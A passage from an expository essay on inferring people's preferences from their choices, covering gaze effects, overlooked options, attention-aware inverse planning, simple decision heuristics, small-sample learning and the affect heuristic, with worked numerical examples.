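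Zylberberg and colleagues tested a different explanation, in which a person decides, looks at the chosen snack, and only then presses the key. Gaze has no effect on the choice in this model, yet the model reproduces the tendency to choose the snack looked at last. It also fits the finding that people's eyes keep moving to the chosen snack just after they press the key. But it can't explain why a longer first look at a snack made people more likely to choose it even when they then looked at the other one. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze probably reflects both how people decide and what they do after deciding, though none of the combined models they tried fit all the findings. Looking therefore probably changes choices less than a θ of 0.3 implies.

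Experiments that interfere with gaze are a better test. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) asked 217 students to choose between a sure number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. The researchers secretly made one option the target. Once a student had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other option for at least 250, both options vanished and the student had to choose. After each choice, the chosen option became less generous and the other more generous, until the student was nearly indifferent between them.

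When the risky option was the target, students on average valued 100 sure points the same as a 50% chance of 266. When the sure option was the target, they valued them the same as a 50% chance of 283. If an observer assumes that utility is the number of points raised to a power, that power is 0.71 in the first case and 0.67 in the second, so the same students look slightly more averse to risk when the sure option was the target. They had nearly always looked at the target last, though they had not looked at it for longer. The effect is small, and when one option was clearly better, students chose it more than 95% of the time.

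Le Pelley and Newell take this as evidence that gaze causes choice. However, their procedure controls when a student has to choose, not where the student looks. If people tend to look at whichever option is ahead, they would often be leaning towards the target when prompted, even if looking had no effect. More direct methods, such as showing one option for longer than the other, avoid this objection and also increase choices of the favoured option. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that gaze amplifies brain signals that track accumulated value. So gaze very likely has some effect on choice, mostly when the options are close in value.

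Treating looking time as a measure of liking would still be a mistake. *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* describes an experiment in which people sometimes had to pick the item they liked more and sometimes the one they liked less, and concludes that attention strengthens whatever evidence matters for the task. Someone deciding which coat to throw away may therefore look longest at the one she likes least.

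### Looking as a way to find out

A person may also look at an option simply to learn how good it is. Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, worked out how someone should look if each moment of looking gives a noisy sample of one option's value, and both sampling and switching between options have a cost. Economists' models of rational inattention likewise assume that people decide what is worth learning. Here the person starts with an expectation *m* of what such options are usually worth, held with a confidence equal to *k* samples. After *n* samples of an option that average *x*, her estimate of its value is

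(k × m + n × x) / (k + n)

Suppose again that A is worth 4 and B is worth 5. She samples A 14 times and B 6 times, and her prior expectation counts as much as 5 samples. For simplicity, each option's samples average to its true value. If she expected such options to be worth 0, she now estimates A at 2.95 and B at 2.73, and chooses A. If she expected 4.5, their true average, she estimates A at 4.13 and B at 4.77, and chooses B. Looking at an option therefore favours it only if she was too pessimistic to begin with. In the food experiments, the best-fitting expectation was 58% of the snacks' average rating.

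This account and the attentional model predict different effects of extra time. In the sampling account, her estimates approach the true values as she keeps looking at both options, even if A always gets 70% of her gaze. In the attentional model, the evidence keeps drifting towards A, so a more cautious person with the same looking habits makes more mistakes. If slowing people down shrinks the effect of gaze, gaze was probably affecting what they knew about the options.

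The sampling account also implies that gaze carries information about value when there are three options but hardly any when there are two. With three, it is best to concentrate on the two that seem best so far and neglect the third. With two, a sample of either can change the decision, so there is no reason to favour the one that seems better. Consistent with this, people looked longer at a snack they liked, even on the first look, when choosing among three, but hardly did so when choosing between two.

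Callaway and colleagues' model is better than the attentional model at predicting how the number and length of looks change over a decision, but it underestimates the link between looking and choosing when there are only two snacks. According to Zylberberg and colleagues, it also makes the same two wrong predictions as the attentional model, so even with a better theory of where people look, it is still unclear how looking affects choice.

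### Options that never come into consideration

People cannot choose an option outside their consideration set, whatever it is worth. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper, larger packet in a dull one. An observer who assumes that she compared the two packets will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

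Suppose that on each visit she notices the cheap packet with probability 20% and, independently, the flashy one with probability 90%. She prefers the cheap one, and she buys whichever packet she likes most among those she has noticed. The table shows what she buys when different packets are on the shelf.

| On the shelf | Buys the cheap packet | Buys the flashy packet | Buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
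| Both packets | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Only the cheap packet | 20% | – | 80% |
| Only the flashy packet | – | 90% | 10% |

Using only the first row, the Boltzmann model ranks the flashy packet above the cheap one and predicts that she would buy the cheap one 71% of the time if the flashy one sold out. She would actually still buy the cheap one 20% of the time, because the flashy packet was never the reason she didn't buy it.

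Economists have worked out how to use such changes. In 2014, Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti analysed people who notice each option *a* with a fixed probability γ(a) and choose the best one they notice:

P(a) = γ(a) × [product of 1 − γ(b) over every option b that she prefers to a]

If removing one option makes a person choose another more often, she prefers the removed option to the other. Removing the cheap packet raises the flashy packet's share from 72% to 90%, while removing the flashy packet leaves the cheap packet's share unchanged, so she prefers the cheap one. The observer can then work out how often she notices each. The method assumes that she notices each packet independently of the others. If the flashy packet distracts her from the cheap one, removing it would raise the cheap packet's share, and the observer would infer the wrong ranking.

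In 2012, Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay made a weaker assumption: removing an option a person hasn't noticed doesn't change what she notices. Suppose she chooses *x*, but switches to something else when *y* is removed. Her attention must have changed, so she must have noticed *y* and chosen *x* over it. This method reveals her preferences only when her choices are inconsistent. If removing an option she didn't choose never changes her choice, she may have compared every option or noticed only one each time, and we can't tell which.

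Observers rarely see a shop remove a product, but they often see prices change. In 2021, Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl used the fact that, when buyers consider every option, a small rise in the price of A sends as many buyers to B as the same rise in the price of B sends to A. Inattention can break this symmetry. If someone's own insurance plan becomes more expensive, she may start to look around, but if a rival plan becomes cheaper by the same amount, she may never find out. The size of the asymmetry shows how often people consider the alternatives. In a laboratory experiment, the method used people's choices alone to recover both their preferences and which options they had considered.

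None of this helps with the riverside path, because closing or resurfacing it would not change what the cyclist does. An observer needs other evidence about an option that has no chance of being considered, and the simplest way to get it is to tell the cyclist about the path and see what she does next.

### When the observer assumes the wrong options

Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward a robot loses when it is wrong about which options a person considered. A simulated person showed the robot the best route she could think of across a grid with patches of lava. The robot inferred her rewards using the Boltzmann model and a wrong set of considered routes, then planned its own route. The researchers used her true rewards to compare its performance with that of a robot that knew which routes she had considered. They drew the sets of routes at random and averaged over 24 cases of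 each kind.

| Did she consider the best route? | Routes the robot thinks she considered | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of those she did | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of those she did, and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of those she did, and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of those she did, and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of those she did, and others | 2.059 |

If she considered the best route, the robot's mistakes did little harm on average. The first two figures cancel exactly because, as long as she would choose the same route from either set, swapping her set with the robot's turns every loss into an equal gain. In individual cases, the error can still be in either direction.

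The last row is much worse than the others, with a largest loss of almost 25, although its typical loss was still zero. A large loss can happen when the cyclist knows only the hill road and a much steeper one, and takes the hill road because it is less steep. The observer doesn't know about the steeper road and assumes that she rejected the flat road and the riverside path. Her choice is the hilliest on the observer's list, so the observer infers that she loves climbing. An observer who also knew about the steeper road would at least see that she had avoided it.

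Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt. That guards against the worst case, but adding options that she never considered also causes the error in the peanut example. They tested one bias that people might really have, considering only routes that end at the goal. When the robot assumed that she had also considered one route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, the loss was 0.666, well above the average in most rows of the table. The random sets of routes don't show how often people's real blind spots cause such losses.

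A robot can detect one kind of mistake by itself. If she chooses a route that isn't on its list, the list must be wrong, and the robot should stop inferring and ask her.

### Features left out of the plan

Someone can also consider every road and still leave out something that matters. Mark Ho and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people plan with a simplified picture of their situation, called a construal, and include a detail only if it improves the plan enough to be worth the effort. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) adds habits of attention to this account and tries to infer them from behaviour.

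They simulated drivers on a grid. Reaching the goal earns 100, hitting a traffic cone costs 10, and hitting a parked car costs 100 and ends the trip. On ice, the car slips sideways 40% of the time. The probability that a driver plans with a given construal rises exponentially with

value of the resulting plan − number of objects in the construal + bias

The plan's value is what it would really earn her, including any skids she did not foresee. The bias is negative for objects she tends to ignore.

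Suppose a patch of ice lies between two cones, and a driver loses 2 points by driving round it. Crossing it loses her 4 on average, since she hits a cone 40% of the time. Thinking of the ice therefore improves her plan by 2, less a penalty of 1 for keeping an extra object in mind. With no bias, she thinks of the ice 73% of the time. With a bias of −10, she thinks of it about once in 8,000 trips. If the ice lies between two parked cars instead, a skid loses her 100 points for the crash and another 100 for missing the goal. Thinking of the ice now improves her plan by 78, which outweighs a bias of −10 but not one of −100. Consistent with this, simulated drivers with the moderate bias drove over one patch of ice but avoided another, while those with the strong bias drove over both and risked hitting parked cars.

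An observer who assumes that the moderately biased driver saw the ice between the cones will conclude that she accepted a 40% chance of hitting a cone to save 2. That choice makes sense only if her penalty for hitting a cone is less than 5, half the true figure. A penalty that low would be a bad guide to how she wants a car to drive on a dry road full of cones.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether standard IRL could fit a biased driver's behavior if the rewards were more flexible. They generated 100 trips by a driver with the moderate bias and gave the observer the true rewards to start with. The observer could then add a bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones, and adjust β, the discount factor and the share of random moves. Even the best combination fitted poorly. The biased driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, but the fitted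 driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver also wandered more and sometimes missed the goal.

The likely reason is that ignoring ice is different from liking it. A driver who ignores ice treats it as ordinary road and crosses it whenever it is on her way, but one who knows about the ice needs a bonus for crossing it that is large enough to outweigh the risk of skidding. That bonus gives her a reason to seek out ice where skidding does little harm and still avoid it elsewhere.

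The experiment used one scenario, which the researchers picked to show the problem, and only a few kinds of bonus. Some reward function could still fit her choices, since rewards set to the logarithm of her choice probabilities always do. But such rewards would only restate her behaviour on this road and would be useless for predicting what she does when the ice melts.

Fitting the bias worked better than fitting the rewards. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, cones and parked cars, and observed 125 trips by each. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but not the one about parked cars. Parked cars are so dangerous that nearly every driver takes them into account, whatever her bias, so her behaviour reveals little about it. Careless drivers' habits are therefore hardest to detect when they concern the most serious dangers.

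The method also worked in more realistic traffic. Using ten scenes Waymo recorded on real roads, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers who each planned around a single other vehicle. About 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover the drivers' biases concerning where the other vehicles were and how they were moving.

The drivers in these scenes were simulated too, though the roads and surrounding traffic were real. The observer also knew the drivers' true rewards, had a complete list of the biases they might have, and could rely on each driver keeping the same construal for a whole trip, whereas a real driver may remember the ice after her first skid. Knowing the rewards is the biggest advantage, because without that knowledge, the observer can't tell from a single trip over the ice whether the driver forgot about it or doesn't mind hitting cones. A warning about the ice would help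 tell the two apart, since only a driver who forgot has a reason to change her route.

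## Choices made with part of the information: simple rules and small samples

The driver who forgot about the ice missed one detail of the road. People also routinely leave out information because they choose by a rule that doesn't use it. Sometimes they never had the information, because they know the odds only from a few cases. An observer can often predict such choices well and still be wrong about the values behind them.

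### Four rules

A satisficer takes the first option she finds that meets her standard, so her choice depends on both her standard and the order in which she searches.

In elimination by aspects, the chooser draws the features by which she drops options at random, with important ones more likely to come up.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed take-the-best in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* as a rule for judgements of fact, such as which of two cities is larger. The chooser goes through the features in a fixed order, stops at the first one on which the options differ, and picks the option that is better on it. For preferences, the order runs from the most important feature to the least. Psychologists call such rules non-compensatory, because no number of advantages on later features can make up for a disadvantage on an earlier one.

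Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed a similar rule for gambles. When the gambles can only win money, it has three steps:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize on offer, take the gamble with the better worst outcome.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble whose worst outcome is less likely.
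3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the larger top prize.

### When the first difference decides

Suppose a woman looking for a flat values a balcony at 3, a quiet street at 2 and a bath at 2. Flat A has only the balcony, and flat B has the quiet street and the bath. If she weighs all three features, she picks B, by 4 to 3, but if she uses take-the-best, she stops at the balcony and picks A.

Suppose an observer sees her choose between every possible pair of such flats. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 fit all her choices, because each feature outweighs all the later ones put together. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 fit just as well. With either set, the observer can predict her next choice between such flats but wrongly ranks A above B. The observer also can't tell whether a balcony is worth twice as much to her as a quiet street or ten times as much, when it is actually worth one and a half times as much.

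The ranking is more accurate than it looks from this pair alone. Three features give eight kinds of flat, which form 28 pairs. The rule picks the better flat in 25 of them, breaks a tie in two, and picks the worse flat only when choosing between A and B.

The strengths of her preferences are a bigger problem. Suppose she can take a flat on a quiet street now, or wait for an even chance of one with a balcony. Waiting is worth 1.5 to her on average and the quiet street is worth 2, so she should take the flat. An observer who settled on weights of 100, 10 and 1 would tell her to wait.

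More choices of the same kind won't help, and neither will her mistakes. Someone who uses take-the-best makes a mistake when she misreads a feature. She may misread whether an advert mentions a balcony as easily as whether it mentions a bath, so her error rate doesn't show how close two flats are in value.

Something similar happens when researchers fit the Boltzmann formula to real choices. *How the twain can meet* (Pachur, Suter and Hertwig, 2017) describes a 1984 study in which Eric Johnson and Robert Meyer varied how many attributes each option had. With more attributes, people relied more on eliminating options, and the weights in a fitted Boltzmann-type model became more extreme. An observer who took those weights literally would conclude that people care more about a product's main attribute when the product's description lists more attributes.

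Elimination by aspects distorts the inference less because it considers features in a random order. If each feature's chance of coming up is proportional to its worth, the balcony comes up first three times in seven, so the woman picks A 43% of the time and B 57%. In any choice between two options, this rule favours the one whose features are worth more in total, so an observer who uses the Boltzmann model ranks them correctly. The observer's estimates of how strongly she prefers one option to another are still unreliable. She always picks a flat with a quiet street and a bath over one with only a quiet street, because no feature could eliminate the first flat, and the observer infers an unlimited preference for a bath that is worth 2.

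With three options, even the ranking inferred from her choices can be wrong. If the agency also lists a second flat just like B, the two share B's 57%. Flat A is then her most frequent choice, although it is the worst of the three.

### Deciding on one feature and choosing well

A person can base a choice on a single feature and still reveal her values accurately. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, describe a rule for choosing between two gambles that each pay a prize or nothing. The chooser calculates the relative difference between the two probabilities of winning (their difference divided by their average) and does the same for the prizes. She then takes the gamble that is better on the feature with the larger relative difference, ignoring the other feature.

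Suppose she is choosing between an 80% chance of $10 and a 50% chance of $18. The probabilities differ by 46% of their average and the prizes by 57% of theirs, so she chooses by prize and takes the second gamble. That gamble is also worth more on average, $9 against $8.

This is no coincidence. Write the probabilities as P + p and P − p, and the prizes as R + r and R − r. The first gamble is worth more on average if

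(P + p)(R + r) > (P − p)(R − r)

which simplifies to

p/P > −r/R

If one gamble has better odds and the other a bigger prize, she chooses the one with the larger relative advantage. Piantadosi and Hayden show that the equivalence still holds if the value she places on money grows more slowly than the amount, or if she distorts the odds, provided the relative differences are calculated from her subjective values and distorted odds. No amount of data on her choices between two such gambles could distinguish her from someone who multiplies value by probability.

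That ambiguity doesn't matter to an observer who wants to infer the chooser's values, because both accounts imply the same values. The problem with take-the-best was its fixed order, which lets a slight advantage on the first feature beat a huge one on the second. In Piantadosi and Hayden's rule, the sizes of the differences determine which feature counts. But the chooser has to look at every feature to compare those sizes, so she saves little effort.

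### Where the search stops

A satisficer's choices reveal little about how much she values any option that meets her standard. Suppose three cafés are worth 6, 8 and 10 to someone who eats at the first one she reaches that is worth at least 7. On four days out of five she reaches the second-best café before the best one, so she eats at the second-best 80% of the time, and an observer concludes that it is her favourite. If she reached each of the two first equally often, the observer would conclude that she likes them equally. She never eats at the café worth 6, so in both cases it looks infinitely bad to the observer.

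Changing the order shows which cafés are good enough for her, but the observer can learn which is best only if her standard varies. If on half of all days she accepts only a café worth 9 or more, she will eat at the best one 60% of the time despite its position. So a change in her stopping rule helps the observer identify the best café here, although it distorted the inferences from sequential sampling.

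It also helps to know which cafés she looked at. The one she chose met her standard and the ones she passed over didn't, but we can't infer anything from her choice about cafés she hadn't reached.

A stopping rule can also look like an attitude to risk. Suppose someone using the priority heuristic chooses between $30 for certain and a gamble that pays either a larger prize or nothing. She takes the sure money unless a tenth of the prize exceeds $30, the difference between the two worst outcomes. She therefore takes the gamble whenever the prize is above $300, whatever the odds. (The full rule rounds the tenth to a convenient number, which this example ignores.) An observer who assumes that she weighs the odds, and that her utility is the amount raised to some power, infers the following.

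| Chance of winning | Prize at which she switches | Prize at which the gamble is worth $30 on average | Inferred power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $300 | $600 | 1.30 |
| 10% | $300 | $300 | 1.00 |
| 20% | $300 | $150 | 0.70 |

A power above 1 means a taste for risk and a power below 1 means an aversion to it, so the same woman seems to like gambles with long odds and dislike those with better odds. Looking at the worst outcome first may well express something she values, such as safety. The fraction of a tenth probably doesn't express anything she values, but it produces the whole pattern in the table.

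Pachur and colleagues simulated people who followed one of five simple rules, then fitted the choices with cumulative prospect theory. This model assumes that people weigh all the information, and its parameters represent their attitudes to gains, losses and probabilities. The fitted model matched between 57% and 95% of the choices, and usually more than 70%. Its parameters indicated that people who always took the gamble with the better worst outcome were averse to risk and insensitive to probabilities, and that people who went for the biggest prize were fond of risk. The researchers suggest using the fitted parameters to detect which rule someone follows. That seems sensible, but parameters used this way describe how a person searches for information and can't also measure what that person wants.

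### What people look at

The same choices often fit several rules, so psychologists also record which information people look at. In the Mouselab method, a computer hides each probability and payoff in a box that the person clicks to open. Someone who weighs everything should open all the boxes and tend to finish one option before starting the next, while someone who uses take-the-best should compare the options one feature at a time and stop at the first feature on which they differ.

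Payne, Bettman and Johnson combined this method with computer simulations in 1988. In the simulations, no rule did well in all conditions, but when time was short several rules were more accurate than the full calculation. In the recordings, people largely adapted in ways that had worked well in the simulations. A hurried chooser may therefore switch to a different rule as well as lower her evidence threshold. If she switches, her errors are no longer symmetrical noise around her old preferences.

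*Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway et al., 2022) reports a Mouselab experiment with 2,368 people, about ten times as many as any earlier one. Participants chose among six gambles with four possible outcomes. They knew how likely each outcome was but had to uncover the payoffs, and in most conditions they paid for each one. When uncovering was free, some people opened nearly every box. When one outcome was much more likely than the rest, more people compared the gambles on that outcome alone, as in take-the-best. As the price rose, more people combined this with satisficing and stopped at the first gamble with a high enough payoff in the most likely outcome. An observer who saw only the choices would think that people care less about unlikely outcomes when the price of uncovering a payoff is higher.

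Whether people use the priority heuristic is much more controversial. Brandstätter and colleagues found that it predicted the majority's choice in 260 problems better than three full-weighing models did. But when Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, separately varied the quantities the heuristic uses, its predictions were barely better than chance. In one condition the worst outcomes differed by a seventh of the top prize, which under the heuristic was enough for his 50 students to stop there and take the safer gamble. But they took the riskier gamble 88% of the time when it was also 40 percentage points less likely than the safer one to end in its worst outcome.

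Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, may explain part of the conflict. They gave 40 students problems for which the priority heuristic and prospect theory predicted opposite choices. The heuristic predicted about 62% of choices correctly when the two gambles were worth about the same on average, but only 25% when one was worth at least five times as much as the other. The students also compared the gambles on single features more when the gambles were close in value. People may first check whether one gamble is obviously better, and use a rule only if neither is. If so, the rule mostly affects close decisions, which an observer relies on to measure how much of one thing a person would give up for another.

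Critics think even this gives simple rules too large a role. *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, an eye-tracking study, cites a comparison in which no available heuristic predicted choices between two-outcome gambles nearly as well as prospect theory. It also points out that people's glances at the numbers are mostly short, which suggests they combine the information quickly and automatically. Prospect theory's good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, since the theory can also fit the choices of simulated people who don't weigh the information at all. The eye movements are harder to dismiss, because opening boxes with a mouse takes effort and may lead people to use rules they wouldn't use if they could see everything at once.

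The recordings don't show how much each piece of information mattered, either. Pachur and colleagues found that students opened the boxes with the top prizes most often, but models that gave top prizes priority predicted choices no better than chance. The students mostly returned to amounts that differed a lot between the gambles, possibly because two similar numbers are easier to remember. As with gaze, the number of looks is a poor measure of what a person cares about. The recordings are more useful for identifying information she never saw, which can't have influenced her choice.

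### Odds learned from a few cases

Even someone who uses all the information she has may not have enough. Suppose the cyclist finds a short cut over a level crossing. It saves her 2 minutes on nine mornings out of ten, but on one in ten a train delays her by 30 minutes, so she loses 1.2 minutes on average by taking it. After seven tries, there is a 48% chance (0.9⁷) that she has never met the train.

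If she hasn't met the delay, she sees only a gain of 2 minutes and keeps taking the short cut. An observer who has read the train timetable and assumes that she has too will conclude that she minds a 30-minute delay less than 18 ordinary minutes, or that she enjoys the gamble, though she may hate both delays and gambling.

If the rare event is good, the error is reversed. Someone who has never seen a gamble pay out will avoid it, and an observer who knows the odds will call her risk-averse.

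In 2004, Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared choices based on stated odds with choices based on sampled outcomes. Half of their 100 students read the odds of each gamble. The other half pressed buttons that each drew one outcome at a time, as often as they liked, before making a single real choice. They typically drew about 15 times in all, or seven or eight times from each gamble. When the choice was between a 10% chance of 32 points and 3 points for certain, 48% of the readers and 20% of the samplers took the risk. When the same amounts were losses, 36% of the readers and 72% of the samplers did. An observer who assumed that everyone knew the odds would think that the samplers disliked risky gains and liked risky losses.

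Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that luck in the draws explained nearly all of the gap between choices from experience and choices from stated odds. When they replaced the true odds with the frequencies each student had actually seen, prospect theory accounted for the choices without assuming that people treat experienced risks differently. Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices in 2018 and confirmed that small samples were the largest cause of the gap. The gap shrank but didn't disappear when the samples matched the true odds, so people also seem to use experienced frequencies differently from stated ones.

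The main fix is therefore to model what the person has seen instead of what is true. Skalse and Abate's result about wrong transition models shows how much the inferred values can depend on this. A navigation company has a record of most of the delays a driver has run into. Few other observers have such a record, and the simplest substitute is to tell the person the odds and see whether her choice changes.

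People who have plenty of experience may still use very little of it. An extreme case is win-stay, lose-shift, in which a person repeats her last choice if it paid off and switches if it didn't. If one option pays off 90% of the time and another 80%, she will choose the better one 67% of the time in the long run. If the options pay off 50% and 40% of the time, she will choose the better one only 55% of the time. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model will rank the options correctly in both cases, but will infer a preference almost four times as strong in the first, although the difference in payoff rates is the same.

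### Values assembled from memory

A small sample can also affect how good an outcome seems. In decision by sampling, which Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006, a person judges an amount by comparing it with a few others that she remembers or sees. The amount's subjective value is the share of those others that it exceeds. Sripada (2026) notes in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* that such a ranking shows which option is better but not by how much.

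Suppose one woman judges gains against remembered sums of $2, $3, $4, $5, $8, $12, $30 and $100. A gain of $10 exceeds five of the eight, $20 exceeds six and $40 exceeds seven. Each doubling exceeds only one more sum, so extra money seems to matter less to her as the gain grows, and an observer would call her averse to risk. A second woman remembers $5, $15, $22, $25, $30, $35, $45 and $60. For her, $10 exceeds one sum, $20 exceeds two and $40 exceeds six, so she seems drawn to risk over these amounts. The two women may have the same use for money and differ only in the sums they have dealt with lately.

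Stewart and colleagues used this to explain the usual shape of people's utility for money. Small sums are much more common than large ones in everyday life, so most people's memories resemble the first woman's. If they are right, a utility curve fitted to someone's choices partly reflects the prices she encounters. It could change when she moves to a more expensive city, even if her needs stay the same.

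Values also appear to change from one choice to the next. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks and then made 210 choices between pairs. When an algorithm allowed the snacks' values to shift during the session, those values predicted choices and decision times better than the stated prices did, and better matched activity in a brain region linked to value.

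The researchers explain this by proposing that people work out what a snack is worth while they deliberate, by searching their memory for reasons to want it. Seeing French fries may make someone notice she wants something salty, and the craving then influences her next few choices. In that case, some of what the Boltzmann model treats as random error is a real, temporary change in what she wants. Thinking longer about one choice wouldn't remove its effect, because the craving influences every memory she draws on.

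This makes ratings harder to use as an independent check on values, since a rating is also a judgement made in a particular mood. An observer should give more weight to a person's recent choices when predicting her next one. A few choices on each of many days are better evidence of what she generally likes than hundreds made in one afternoon.

### Shortcuts as a good use of effort

These shortcuts make values harder to infer because the observer has to guess which of many a person used. If people used the best shortcut for each situation, the observer could work out which one to expect.

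Krueger and colleagues calculated the best shortcuts for their experiment. They treated deliberation as a separate decision problem, in which a person can pay at each step to uncover another payoff or stop and choose. An algorithm then searched for the policy that earned the most after costs. It had no list of known rules, but its policies included take-the-best, nearly full weighing and two mixtures of take-the-best with satisficing, all of which the participants also used. In *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024) searched for short programs that earn high rewards and found win-stay, lose-shift among the simplest. Another program, which counted wins and ignored losses, did slightly better. An observer might think that someone who learns this way doesn't mind losing.

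Gigerenzer and Goldstein presented take-the-best as a challenge to the classical view of rationality, since it works well while ignoring most of the information. *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way* replies that simple rules can succeed only because they approximate what a rational calculation would recommend. The observer has reason to hope that this is right, because the closer a rule comes to the full calculation, the more often a person's choices will favour what she values most. In the example of the flats, the choice was wrong in only one of the 28 pairs.

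A theory of the best shortcuts also lets us infer values from how much people search. Sripada argues that people who use heuristics still rely on value, because value can guide which strategy they use. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, people did open more boxes when the payoffs varied more. The effort someone puts into a decision may therefore show how much is at stake for her, even if her choice reveals little.

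However, the best policy stays the same if a person values every payoff twice as much and also dislikes looking twice as much. Someone who opens only one box may not care about the outcome, or may be tired. Krueger and colleagues could separate the two because they set the payoffs and the price of a click. In ordinary life an observer knows neither, so the amount of search reveals only how large the stakes are relative to the effort, much as choice frequencies reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards.

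The participants also fell well short of the best policy, earning 57% as many points as the algorithm. Krueger and colleagues attribute 63% of the shortfall to using the wrong strategy for the situation, and more than half of that to people who gambled without looking at anything. A further 23% may reflect burdens that the model left out, such as the effort of clicking. An observer who assumed that people followed the best policy would have to conclude that those who gambled blindly found looking extremely burdensome or didn't care about the prize at all.

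The theory is therefore more useful as a starting point than as an assumed model of behaviour. An observer can use it to estimate which rules are likely in a given situation, then update those odds using the person's choices and searches. The candidates should also include rules that no calculation of costs would produce, such as repeating yesterday's choice out of habit or going by a feeling about one of the options.

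## Choices guided by feeling

A feeling about an option can replace nearly all the weighing. Our cyclist, for instance, takes the flat road on most mornings just because the hill road makes her uneasy. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, propose that people learn from experience to attach good and bad feelings to their mental images of things, and then often consult the overall feeling because that is easier than going through the pros and cons. They named this shortcut the affect heuristic.

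An observer has to distinguish a feeling about the option from two other feelings. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) separates the emotion a person has while choosing from the emotion she expects the outcome to bring. If the cyclist expects to feel proud at the top of the hill, her pride is a consequence of taking that road, and a reward function can include it like any other consequence. The dread she feels at the fork may bear little relation to what will happen. She may also be in a bad mood unrelated to either road, because she slept poorly.

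Mood is probably the easiest to deal with, because it should average out over many days unless it coincides with particular choices, as it would for someone who only shops for food when she is tired. Its effects also look inconsistent. Loewenstein and colleagues describe experiments in which a small gift, such as a bag of sweets, put people in a good mood and made them less willing to gamble. Alempaki and colleagues tested over 1,900 people and found that priming them with a good or bad experience had no systematic effect, but those who felt better took more risk.

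### Beliefs that follow feelings

People usually judge riskier things to be less beneficial. If anything, risk and benefit should go together, since societies tend to ban activities that are dangerous and useless. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars, surfing and nuclear power. About half the students had five seconds for each rating, and the rest had as long as they liked. For a typical item, students who thought it riskier also thought it less beneficial, with an average correlation of −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without. Within each student's own ratings, the correlations averaged −0.45 and −0.33, a difference that was only borderline significant.

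In a second study, 213 American students read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of a technology. After a text about the good safety record of nuclear power, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. The average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits. For individual students, a text moved the rating it addressed in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

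In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second study with 1,552 people and found the same pattern, except that reading about low benefits did not raise the perceived risk. They point out that neither study shows that feeling causes the pattern, since some people may take "risky" to mean "bad".

Whatever the cause, the result makes asking a person what she believes a less reliable remedy for wrong beliefs about consequences. Suppose another cyclist avoids the hill road only because she hates climbing, and would ride ten extra minutes to avoid it. Her dislike makes the road seem more dangerous to her, and she puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000. An observer who trusts this figure, and thinks that only time and safety matter to her, will infer that she minds an accident as much as 10,000 minutes of riding. The observer may then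 recommend the hill road once it has a protected cycle lane, even though she would still have to climb the hill.

Stated beliefs are probably more reliable about familiar things. The essay *The Affect Heuristic* describes a study by Yoav Ganzach in which financial analysts expected higher returns from riskier stocks when the stocks were familiar. They tended to judge unfamiliar stocks as good or bad overall, and expected the good ones to have high returns and low risk, and the bad ones low returns and high risk.

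### A kiss or fifty dollars

Choices guided by feeling may also respond to odds differently from choices guided by calculation. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked 40 people to imagine choosing between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was chosen by 35% when both options were certain, and by 70% of a separate group when each had only a 1% chance.

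A person who weighs options by expected value cannot, under any single reward function, prefer the money in the first case and the kiss in the second. Let *K* be the value of the kiss to her, *C* the value of $50, and zero the value of getting nothing.

1. She takes the certain $50, so C > K.
2. A 1% chance of the kiss is worth 0.01 × K to her, and a 1% chance of the money is worth 0.01 × C.
3. She takes the chance of the kiss, so 0.01 × K > 0.01 × C.
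4. Dividing both sides by 0.01 gives K > C, which contradicts step 1.

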